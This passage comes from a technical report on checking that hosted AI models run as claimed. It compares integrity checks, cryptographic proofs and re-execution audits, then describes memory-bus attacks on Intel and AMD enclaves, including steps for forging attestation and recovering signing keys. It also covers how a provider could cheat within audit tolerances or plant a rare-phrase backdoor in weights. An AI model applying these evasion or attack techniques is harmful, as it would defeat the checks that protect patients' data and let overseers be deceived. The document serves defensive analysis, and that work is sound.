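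Because the weights W don't change, the enclave can do most of the checking in advance. It picks a secret random vector s and computes t = Ws once. When the GPU returns y as the result for an input x, the enclave compares y·s with x·t. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this check takes 8,192 multiplications, while computing the layer takes 16.8 million. But an operator who learned s could add an error whose product with s is zero, and the check would pass. Slalom's integrity therefore depends on the enclave keeping s secret. Reusing s also weakens the bound, by at most a factor of n after n checks.

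The enclave can also hide the input x from the GPU. It adds a random mask r to x, has the GPU compute the layer on x + r, and subtracts the layer's output for r, which it computed beforehand. The GPU still sees the weights, so masking the input does not protect them from theft.

Slalom raised throughput 6- to 20-fold with checking alone, and 4- to 11-fold with both checking and masking, compared with running everything in the enclave. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom still ran at less than half the speed of an unprotected GPU.

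This check requires integer arithmetic. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for models, are rounded after each operation, so A(Br) and Cr would differ slightly even if the server were honest. Allowing small differences would let small falsifications through, and the error bound would no longer apply. Tramèr and Boneh multiplied every weight and input by 256, rounded to whole numbers and worked modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. This prime is larger than any value their networks produced, so no value wrapped around and came out wrong. The rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

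### Checking without a TEE

Freivalds' test is hard to apply to language models. In the decode phase, a single request multiplies each weight matrix by one vector instead of by another matrix, so multiplying the weights by a random vector for the test takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Slalom avoids this by keeping a secret in an enclave on the server, but a hospital laptop has no such enclave to use.

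*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by checking only a few random positions. A server that changed one number in 4,096 would probably go undetected this way, so *Maverick* also applies an error-correcting code, which turns the list of results into a longer one in which any error affects about half the positions. The chance that 31 random positions all miss an error is then about one in two billion. The encoded weights are public and anyone can recompute them, so the client doesn't have to keep anything secret after the check. On one CPU thread, checking a product with a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with 135 to compute it.

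In the mode that only checks correctness, the server runs the whole model and sends the client the result of every matrix product. The client repeats the non-linear steps and confirms that each token is the one with the highest score. A laptop and a desktop with a small GPU, neither of which could run Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 alone, could use it this way at 7–15 and 24–33 tokens per second, respectively. Merbaum and colleagues also use integers for the matrix products, but convert back to floating point in between. This limits the loss of accuracy, and perplexity changed by at most 0.2%.

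The main drawback is network traffic. With Qwen3-32B, the client receives 13.8 megabytes for each generated token, so a 256-token summary would require about 3.5 gigabytes, not counting the record itself. The tests used a connection of one gigabit per second. The client also needs the model's public weights to verify the encoded ones, so the method suits open models.

A second mode hides the prompt by masking, but it requires a round trip for every matrix product. Merbaum and colleagues propose it mainly for data centres, where a GPU in a TEE could pass most of its work to ordinary GPUs beside it. Slalom uses the same arrangement, but with a slow CPU enclave instead of a trusted GPU.

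### Cryptographic proofs: commitments and sum-checks

A cryptographic proof is a file that the provider attaches to the answer, and anyone can check it without the weights or the server's cooperation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the building blocks.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without listing them. A common form is a Merkle tree, in which the provider hashes each block of weights, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any weight would change that last hash. The provider can later reveal a single block and show it belongs to the tree.

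Next, the provider has to show that long sums are correct, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The sum-check protocol does this without the checker adding up the terms. Suppose the provider states that 2, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 17. These four numbers are the values of

g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, say 101.

1. The provider adds up g over both values of y and sends the result, 5 + 7x. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 5 + 12 = 17, as stated.
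2. The checker picks a random x, say 4, where 5 + 7x = 33. The provider must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 33, and sends g(4, y) = 14 + 5y. The checker gets 14 + 19 = 33.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 10, where 14 + 5y = 64. It now needs only one value, g(4, 10), which is also 64. In a real system, the provider proves this value from the commitment.

A provider who falsely stated 18 would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 5 + 8x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the provider has at most a 1 in 101 chance that the random x falls there. Otherwise, the provider must defend another false statement in the next round, and so on until the last one contradicts the commitment. Real systems draw the random numbers from a far larger set, which makes a lucky match much less likely. A sum of 4,096 terms takes only 12 rounds, because doubling the number of terms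 adds just one round.

The checker doesn't have to be online for this, because both sides derive each "random" number by hashing everything sent so far. The provider cannot predict or steer the hash in any useful way. For non-linear functions, the provider proves that every input-output pair in the computation appears in a table of all permitted pairs.

### How fast the provers are

Two systems published in November 2026 prove inference for models of useful size on one GPU. FlashProve comes from Anthropic and academic collaborators. Solberg (2026) developed Sable at the company MoonMath.ai and tested it on an RTX PRO 6000.

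| System | Model and work proved | Proving time | Size of each proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 1 H100 | Llama 4, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |

Verification needs no GPU. At public rental prices, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so a hospital could reasonably buy one for an important record.

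FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens the model processes, most of which belong to the prompt. Under the default policy, each proof certifies only the next token after the 1,024-token window, so proving a 256-token summary would take 256 proofs, or about 40 minutes of GPU time even in full batches. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser standard than requiring the highest-scoring token. Sable proves the whole reply in one go, including where it stops and how the server sampled it.

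Both systems use roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Solberg's headline figure is 41 to 50 times, but it is measured against an integer version of the model that runs more slowly than standard software. Solberg's factor is about 90 for a 4,096-token request when compared with SGLang using 8-bit numbers. FlashProve's measured overhead was 72 to 94 times, relative to vLLM.

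The gains over earlier provers are still large. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama 4 model. FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times faster per token. zkLLM (2024) needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100. Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, though its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores and zkLLM also hides the weights. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but has not published its code.

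Part of the improvement comes from smaller numbers. Many older systems work with numbers of about 256 bits, and a GPU needs several instructions to multiply two of them. Sable's numbers fit in 31 bits. However, this brings back the wrap-around problem from Slalom in a more dangerous form, because a dishonest provider could change a result by a multiple of the prime and still satisfy the equations. Solberg therefore had to show that no value in any equation can grow large enough to wrap around.

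Other gains came from keeping work on the GPU. Solberg recorded the commands for one layer as a CUDA graph and replayed them for the others, which cut a 64-layer proof from 133 seconds to 106. He also moved the hashing that generates the random numbers onto the GPU, so the GPU no longer had to wait for the CPU after each of several thousand rounds per layer.

Memory remains a constraint. Proving 16,384 tokens involves about 600 billion intermediate values, which take up several terabytes, so Sable discards them and recomputes each layer as needed. Specialised chips have not yet helped much with proofs for language models. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators for cryptographic proofs and found only three that had been tried on machine learning, all with networks of the type used for images. Many designs speed up one operation, but another then becomes the bottleneck.

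### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof applies to an integer version of the model, which the provider has to serve and which is not quite the same as the original. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions and had 8.3% higher perplexity. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests. FlashProve's version chose the same token as the original at 91–93% of positions.

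Someone must also check that the commitment belongs to the right model. If the weights are open, anyone can do this by recomputing the commitment. For a closed model, the hospital learns only that the same committed weights answered each time. A safety evaluator can still help by demanding proofs during testing and publishing the commitment, so that customers can later compare it with theirs.

Sable isn't suitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they disclose nothing about the weights, although Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something. Zero knowledge doesn't hide the patient's record from the server, which has to read it to run the model.

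The hospital must also trust the verifying program. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean too. The faster C++ verifier has no such proof, but it gave the same results as the Lean verifier in every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system.

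### Why running the model again gives different numbers

A simpler check is to run the model again and compare the outputs. The obstacle is floating-point rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

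A GPU splits a long sum among many cores, and the split may vary with the chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch. Because of rounding, different splits can give slightly different totals. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that small difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then change as well.

Software can remove some of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs whose results don't depend on the batch, and SGLang has adopted them, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes. Differences between chips are harder to eliminate. Merbaum and colleagues eliminated them for the non-linear steps by using only five basic operations that the floating-point standard defines exactly and running them in a fixed order.

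Most methods accept the variation and measure it. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the model together and compares the internal values or the token scores. This needs only a prefill pass, so it is much faster than generating a new answer, which might also diverge from the provider's after a few words.

*DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test. The test starts by assuming that the provider followed an agreed specification of the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed, and that any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise. An auditor can set the threshold for rejecting this assumption by running the specified model many times on the hardware and software that providers are allowed to use, then choosing a value that only a small share of these runs, say 1%, exceed. The more kinds of hardware the auditor permits, the higher the threshold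 will generally have to be.

### Detection rates, and cheating within the tolerance

With *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. That is about 2 kilobytes for 256 tokens, compared with 18.8 megabytes for a single FlashProve proof. In its tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

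Later results use AUC, the probability that a cheating run looks more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The research programme MATS reports that a variant of DiFR that compares compressed internal values detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens.

Milder cheating is harder to catch. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests whether a provider can be caught promising 16-bit weights but serving 8-bit ones. Detection was mostly reliable for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion, at a threshold where 1% of honest runs were falsely flagged, only 11% of cheating runs were detected on mathematics and 4% on code.

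Auditors who see only the returned text have even less evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test in which a simple text classifier detected 8-bit weights almost perfectly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (AUC 0.99) but not at all on the 8-billion-parameter one (0.45). An advantage of such audits is that they don't require the provider's cooperation.

These figures are for specific, mostly crude forms of cheating. An attacker who knows the threshold can aim to stay under it. For example, when two tokens have nearly equal scores, honest runs could produce either, so the check has to accept both and the attacker can choose. An attacker might also alter the weights so that the model behaves normally except on a rare phrase. An audit would then find only small discrepancies unless it included a reply to that phrase. Fingerprints of internal values also don't show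 how the provider picked tokens from the scores, so the validators in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on strangers' computers, checked sampling separately.

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC in practice, with audits up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Validators can check a random sample of the work, withhold payment for bad results and impose penalties. Sampling is likely to catch a provider that cheats to save money, because each cheated reply saves little and the provider has to cheat often. A provider that cheats on 5% of replies has a 99.4% chance of being caught in 100 random audits, assuming that each audit works. But an intruder who changes only one patient's summary can be caught only if an auditor picks that reply.

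### Compared with a signature from the chip

| Method | Extra cost | What a successful check shows | Hardware the hospital still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation in CC mode | Under 1% to more than half of throughput | A genuine chip started the expected program | The server's CPU and GPU, including keys and firmware |
| Slalom | More than half of an unprotected GPU's speed | The linear layers are correct, apart from a tiny chance of error | The enclave's CPU |
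| Maverick, checking only | About 14 MB of traffic per token for a 32-billion-parameter model | The open model produced this reply | The hospital's own computer |
| Cryptographic proof | About 70–95 times the GPU time | The committed integer model produced the tokens covered | The computer that verifies the proof |
| Fingerprint and re-execution | As little as 1% of generation time per audited reply | The reply is close to what the stated model would produce | The auditor's computer |

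Attestation adds by far the least overhead of any way to get assurance about every reply, and it comes with confidentiality. But it verifies the program, not the result. A processor with a defective multiplier would still sign a valid report, and someone with a stolen device key could sign one for a machine that offers no protection. Neither the defect nor the stolen key would help an attacker forge a cryptographic proof, which fails if the numbers are wrong for any reason.

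Re-execution creates a confidentiality problem because the auditor needs the patient's record and the model's weights. The owner of a closed model is unlikely to hand over its weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs the reference computation inside a TDX enclave, which can keep both the record and the weights from the auditor but again requires trust in Intel's chip.

A provider could combine the methods by running every request in CC mode and proving a random sample. Proving a reply takes about 90 times the normal GPU time, so proving one reply in 100 would nearly double the provider's GPU use. Re-executing the same share would add about 0.01% at best. The provider would also have to serve the integer model to everyone, since it couldn't know in advance which replies it would have to prove.

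## Attack experiments on the memory bus

In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik extracted the key that a processor's attestation reports depend on from a fully updated Intel server. They did this by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Most of the several experiments on the memory of protected servers exploit the same design decision. To protect a server's whole memory, chip makers gave up freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data written, and chose an encryption mode that produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address.

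### The tree that kept early SGX memory fresh

Someone who taps the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory modules, sees only ciphertext.

The first version of SGX, Intel's TEE for single processes, gave every 64-byte line of protected memory a counter that rose with each write. The encryption depended on the counter, so the same data had a different encrypted form each time it was written. SGX also stored a tag with each line, computed from the data and the counter, so an old line would not match the current count.

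This works only if an attacker cannot also restore an old counter. Counters inside the processor would be safe, but a terabyte of memory has about 17 billion lines, and 8-byte counters for all of them would fill nearly 140 gigabytes. SGX therefore kept its counters in ordinary memory and protected them with more counters, arranged in an integrity tree. Each group of counters had a tag that depended on a counter one level up, and only the root, at the top of the tree, stayed in the chip.

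Suppose the line that holds "consent given" has counter 4, the group of counters above it has counter 11, and the root is 30. When the program writes "consent withdrawn", the three values become 5, 12 and 31. An attacker who restores the old line fails because its tag matches 4 and the counter is now 5. Restoring the 4 as well fails because the tag on that group of counters matches 11 and the counter above is now 12. Restoring the 11 as well fails because its tag matches a root of 30, and the attacker cannot change the 31 inside the chip.

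The drawback is extra memory traffic. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead protection, describes how the processor climbs the tree from the leaf towards the root to check a line. If each group holds eight counters, the tree has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. With the larger tree, one 64-byte read would cause about a dozen more in the worst case. Processors reduce this traffic by caching recently used counters, but caching helps less when programs jump around a large memory. With 8-byte counters and tags, the tree and tags would also add more than a quarter to the memory required.

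Early SGX could use the tree because it protected only 96 megabytes, by *SecDDR*'s figure. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail*, a summary of the October 2025 experiment, that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server version of SGX and the newer TDX both use AES-XTS, and AMD's SEV-SNP uses a close relative. None of them keeps a counter for each line, so old contents decrypt correctly and repeated contents look identical once encrypted.

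### How repeated ciphertexts become a dictionary

Suppose a program in a TEE goes through a questionnaire and writes each answer, "yes" or "no", to the same 16-byte block of memory. Someone tapping the bus sees these encrypted blocks, shortened here to two characters:

7F, 7F, C2, 7F, C2

The observer can tell that the first, second and fourth answers are the same. If the observer also knows that the first answer was "no", then 7F means "no" and C2 means "yes", and the observer can read the whole questionnaire without learning the AES key. An observer could learn the first answer by guessing, or by submitting their own questionnaire that the program processes at the same address.

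Intel's (2026) technical paper on its memory protection describes the same weakness. Each 64-byte line consists of four separate blocks, so an attacker can build four dictionaries per line. Intel promises confidentiality only against attackers who see the ciphertext once, for example by stealing a memory module. It suggests that programmers add random data to predictable blocks. The random data has to change with every write, because adding it once just makes the dictionary bigger, and it takes up extra space.

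A dictionary is little use against ordinary text, because 16 bytes of a patient's record have too many possible values and rarely repeat at the same address. The danger is greatest when a program handles a secret in small pieces with few possible values, as code that signs messages often does.

### Cheaper equipment, from 2020 to Battering RAM

The first of these experiments predates the weakness. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the bus in 2020 and recorded which addresses a protected program used. Addresses travel unencrypted, and the order in which a program visits them can reveal something about its data. An integrity tree doesn't hide the addresses or their order. The attack was limited because a request appears on the bus only when the data isn't already in the processor's cache. Chuang and colleagues cite this work for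 an equipment cost of about $170,000. For several years, operators of TEE services could argue that such attacks needed a well-funded laboratory.

The BadRAM attack (2024) needed less than $10 of equipment. A memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer at startup. The researchers changed the reported size to make the module appear larger than it was. The processor then used extra addresses that led to the same memory as existing ones. Because the processor checks access by address, an attacker could bypass the checks by using the extra address. On AMD servers, this was enough to forge the attestation of a confidential virtual machine. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers took part, Intel and AMD have since added software fixes. Intel's firmware checks for duplicated addresses before allowing confidential computing to start.

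Battering RAM, which the same team published with the University of Birmingham in autumn 2025, gets past such checks. It uses an interposer, a circuit board between the processor and a memory module that can observe or alter the traffic. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and creates the duplicated addresses later. It costs under $50, according to Keysight (2025), and works with DDR4, the older of the two generations of memory in current servers.

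Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write any memory that belongs to an SGX enclave (the protected process). Intel's paper describes a single encryption key for all SGX memory, which probably explains why the attacker gets such full access. If an attacker records an encrypted line while its address belongs to the victim, and puts it back when the address belongs to the attacker's own enclave, the chip decrypts it for the attacker. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, so an attacker cannot read a victim's memory this way, but Battering RAM could still falsify AMD's attestation.

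The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix this. Intel replied that AES-XTS memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, that it had said so in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. AMD said that its threat model excludes physical access.

### WireTap and TEE.fail: reading a signing key off the bus

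WireTap, another attack from autumn 2025, uses a passive interposer, which reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They used it on a DDR4 server to extract the key SGX uses to sign attestations. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* puts the time needed at 45 minutes or less.

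The signatures follow a formula with a weak point:

s = (h + r·d) / k

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and k is a secret number that the signer picks anew for each signature. The signature consists of r, which depends on k, and s. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime. Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange the formula and compute the private key:

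d = (s·k − h) / r

For example, if h is 10, r is 7, d is 5 and k is 3, then s is 45/3, or 15. An observer who learns that k is 3 can compute d as (15 × 3 − 10)/7, which is 5.

To compute r quickly, the signing program prepares a table and uses a few bits of k at a time to choose an entry. With four bits at a time, the table has only 16 entries. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, then watched which ones the program used. Each match revealed a few more bits of k. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

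TEE.fail, by largely the same group, extended this to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment again cost under $1,000. It could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, but the researchers also controlled the machine's operating system, so they could steer the data they wanted onto that channel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also mentions that the attacker must control the operating system kernel. This requirement is less of an obstacle because a TEE is supposed to withstand an operator who has that control.

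On Intel machines, an Intel-supplied enclave certifies the keys that sign both SGX and TDX reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this enclave's own key from a server that Intel's checking procedure rated "UpToDate", its best status. They could then certify their own attestation keys and use any computer to sign any report they liked. They believe they were the first to do this to a fully trusted TDX system.

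Better protection for that one enclave would not be enough. In a second test, the group attacked Secret instead of Intel's key. Secret is a blockchain network that runs its contracts in SGX and had a market value of $57 million. All its validators share one master key. The researchers took a private key directly from a Secret enclave and used it to get the master key.

AMD's latest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD added it after earlier software-only attacks. The feature doesn't protect the memory bus, where Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. The code they attacked was "constant-time", meaning that its timing doesn't depend on the key. This protects against timing attacks, but the values the code writes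 to memory still depend on the key.

Intel's short announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope.

These statements are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's threat model, which covers interposers on main memory. The Intel or AMD processor encrypts main memory, and neither company promises to stop an interposer. An AI model's owner who reads only NVIDIA's document would wrongly expect protection against such attacks.

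### How unprotected workloads passed NVIDIA's check

Chuang and colleagues also ran two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation check because the group used a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They did not break a GPU, extract a GPU's key or forge an NVIDIA signature.

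A GPU's attestation report doesn't show which computer the chip is in or whose data it is processing. The hospital learns that from the software in the confidential virtual machine, which is supposed to check the GPU attached to it and send the patient's record only to that GPU. The hospital trusts that software because the CPU has signed a report of the software's measurement.

With Intel's signing key, an attacker can undo this step by step:

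1. The attacker runs an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, and signs a false TDX report with the measurement that the hospital expects. The report includes a public key that the attacker has made.
2. The program obtains a GPU report from a genuine GPU somewhere else and passes it on.
3. The hospital checks both reports. Intel's certificates lead to the first signature and NVIDIA's to the second, so both are valid.
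4. The hospital encrypts the record with the public key from the first report, and the attacker decrypts it.

The GPU report is true but unrelated to the machine that receives the record. The model can run on any GPU with confidential computing (CC) mode off, which lets the attacker read everything.

Tying the GPU's report to a particular server would not have been enough either, because in NVIDIA's procedure the GPU does not check the virtual machine that checks it. An attacker with a forged CPU report could connect a genuine GPU in CC mode to an unprotected program. The GPU would agree on encryption keys with that program and encrypt all its traffic for the attacker. As long as the GPU relies on a CPU to handle its data, its protection can be no better than the CPU's attestation.

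The same dependence limits the protection that the GPU's sealed-in memory provides. All these experiments target the CPU's memory modules, which plug into sockets, and nobody in this line of work has tapped the high-bandwidth memory inside an H100's package. But the record and the weights normally pass through the CPU's memory on their way to the GPU, so an attacker who can forge the CPU's report gets them before the GPU does.

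### DDRop: writes that never arrive

TEE.fail could read DDR5 memory but not alter it, and Battering RAM's method is impractical on DDR5 because the newer memory uses a different command format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to interfere, using an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write. The old contents stay in place and decrypt correctly when the processor next reads them, so without freshness protection the processor cannot detect that the write was lost.

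The group, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, disclosed the DDRop attack in September 2026. The parts for one interposer and its controller cost $159 when built in a batch of ten. With earlier DDR5 interposers, the attacker had to slow the memory down so that second-hand laboratory equipment could keep up, which made the tampering easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and the attacker needs only one visit to install the interposer and does everything else through software. *SecDDR* had described a related stale-data attack on protected memory four years earlier.

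The most serious results concern Intel TDX. A virtual machine uses page tables to translate its own addresses into physical ones. In TDX, trusted firmware manages the page tables that matter for isolation and encrypts them with the virtual machine's key. To set up a new table, the firmware first fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever entries the attacker put in that memory beforehand, and the processor follows them. An attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server, and this step works every time.

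De Meulemeester and colleagues used it in two ways.

The first attack targeted somebody else's virtual machine. TDX keeps a record of each machine's settings, including a debug flag. The flag is always off in normal use because it lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory. The record is encrypted under the victim's key, which the attacker doesn't have, so anything the attacker writes there decrypts to noise. The flag is a single bit, so noise turns it on half the time. If attempts are independent, at least one in five would succeed about 97% of the time. The attacker then copies the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original settings. The victim continues to run, and its attestation looks the same as before.

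In the second attack, the researchers started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The record holding the measurement is encrypted under that machine's key, so the attacker can write exactly the value needed. When the machine requested an attestation report, the firmware signed one containing the false measurement. The signature was genuine, though the researchers had not stolen a key.

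The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on AMD "more limited". De Meulemeester and colleagues report that they could interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD but forge attestation only on Intel. AMD's chips also lack freshness protection, so the difference probably comes from how each maker arranges its page tables and records. Both companies accepted the findings and repeated that physical access is outside their threat models.

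### What cryptographic integrity mode adds

Intel offers an optional cryptographic integrity mode for TDX and SGX on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 P-core processors. The default, logical integrity mode, marks each line of memory to show whether it belongs to a TEE but adds no tag that would reveal tampering.

In cryptographic integrity mode, the memory controller computes a 28-bit tag for each line (Intel's paper gives 29 in some places). The tag depends on the encrypted data, the address, the encryption key and the ownership mark. The controller stores it in the spare bits that memory modules provide for error correction. This requires no additional memory or bandwidth, but it weakens error correction. An attacker who changes a line at random has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching a 28-bit tag.

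Intel's paper rates the two modes as follows:

| Protection | Attacker | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Software | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Software | Yes | Yes, with extra protection against induced memory errors |
| Replay of old data | Software | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Physical | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Physical | No | Partial |
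| Replay of old data | Physical | No | No |

The last row follows because the tag doesn't include a counter, so an old line still matches its old tag. DDRop doesn't have to restore the old line or its tag, because the two are stored together and a discarded write leaves both unchanged.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the attacker's side. The stronger mode prevents tampering across different keys, so it stops the debug-flag attack. The attacker's noise would fail the tag check, and the processor would reject the line. Intel also recommends the mode against attacks like Battering RAM. But the mode does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because the keys match in that case.

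Cryptographic integrity mode would protect a virtual machine already handling the hospital's records from DDRop's debug attack, but it would not prevent an operator from starting a rogue machine, giving it the trusted machine's measurement and directing the hospital's next connection to it. The mode also still uses AES-XTS, so identical data still produces identical ciphertext and the dictionary attack in TEE.fail remains possible. Intel's table reflects this by giving both modes the same rating for confidentiality against a physical attacker.

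A complete fix needs new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption engine in existing processors. One option would be to bring back counters and trees in a form practical for a terabyte of memory. *SecDDR* instead protects the connection between the processor and the memory module, where both ends can count messages, as on a network link. This avoids the tree but requires memory modules with some cryptographic circuits.

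### Who is supposed to guard the server?

Intel and AMD have consistently excluded these attacks, and their documents did so before anyone carried them out. They reason that a server TEE runs in a locked data centre, where the operator provides the physical security. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on. It also notes that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying the certificates it holds.

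The researchers answer that this misdescribes why people buy the technology. Many applications use TEEs "with the explicit goal of avoiding operator trust", as Chuang and colleagues put it, yet the party with the easiest physical access to a server is its operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways in which an attacker could get the brief access they need:

- a technician, administrator or contractor who can open the racks
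- tampering with memory modules during delivery or installation
- a government or police force that compels the operator to allow it

The gap is widest in blockchain services. Many of these let anyone join the network with a machine at home if it presents a valid attestation. The machine is not in a locked data centre, and its owner may have a direct financial motive to attack it. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with forged attestation could extract secrets from BuilderNet and trade ahead of its users without detection. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month.

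Customers were unlikely to learn all this from service providers. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, reports that more than a dozen organisations gave assurances that were confusing, misleading or false. Meta said its use of SEV-SNP for WhatsApp includes protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chip.

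For customers, the researchers have the stronger argument. Intel and AMD can fairly say they broke no promise, because their threat models exclude physical attacks, but that doesn't help a hospital that chose confidential computing to avoid relying on the cloud company's staff. With current server processors, the hospital still has to trust the staff not to open the machine, or the company to stop them. This requires much less trust than letting every administrator read memory from a keyboard, but more than the phrase "even from the cloud provider" suggests.

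### Price and frequency

| Experiment | Target | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2020 | Hardware enclaves | About $170,000, as cited by Chuang and colleagues | Pattern of memory addresses |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Under $10 | Forged attestation, since fixed |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Under $50 | SGX memory read and written, AMD attestation falsified |
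| WireTap, 2025 | SGX on DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key from a fully updated Intel server |
| DDRop, 2026 | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | $159 | Forged TDX attestation, victim's memory read |

These experiments show that the attacks are possible on commercially available machines, and roughly what the parts cost. A single working demonstration is enough to establish both, and to refute the old argument that such attacks require an expensive laboratory. The prices exclude the skill and months of work that went into each design. The DDRop figure, for instance, leaves out research and assembly, and the project had nine authors. A second attacker would need much less skill and time, because the teams behind Battering RAM and DDRop have published their designs.

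The experiments do not measure how often anyone carries out such attacks in a data centre. The researchers used machines they controlled and had as much time as they wanted. An intruder in a commercial data centre would have to get past guards and cameras, find the right server among thousands, and insert a board without anyone asking why the machine was off. A dishonest operator would face none of these obstacles. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because a victim of DDRop keeps running with its attestation intact and a report signed with a stolen key passes every check.

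The key stolen in TEE.fail can sign reports for any computer, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the server that the hospital thinks it is using. The attacker can legally buy one genuine Intel machine, take it apart at home, and use its key until Intel finds out and revokes its certificate. The hospital therefore has to assume that nobody hostile has physical access to any machine, anywhere in the world, whose attestation it would accept. A customer can reduce the number of machines it has to trust by accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places, or by demanding proof of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services began to adopt both measures after the disclosure.

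## Attack experiments by software alone

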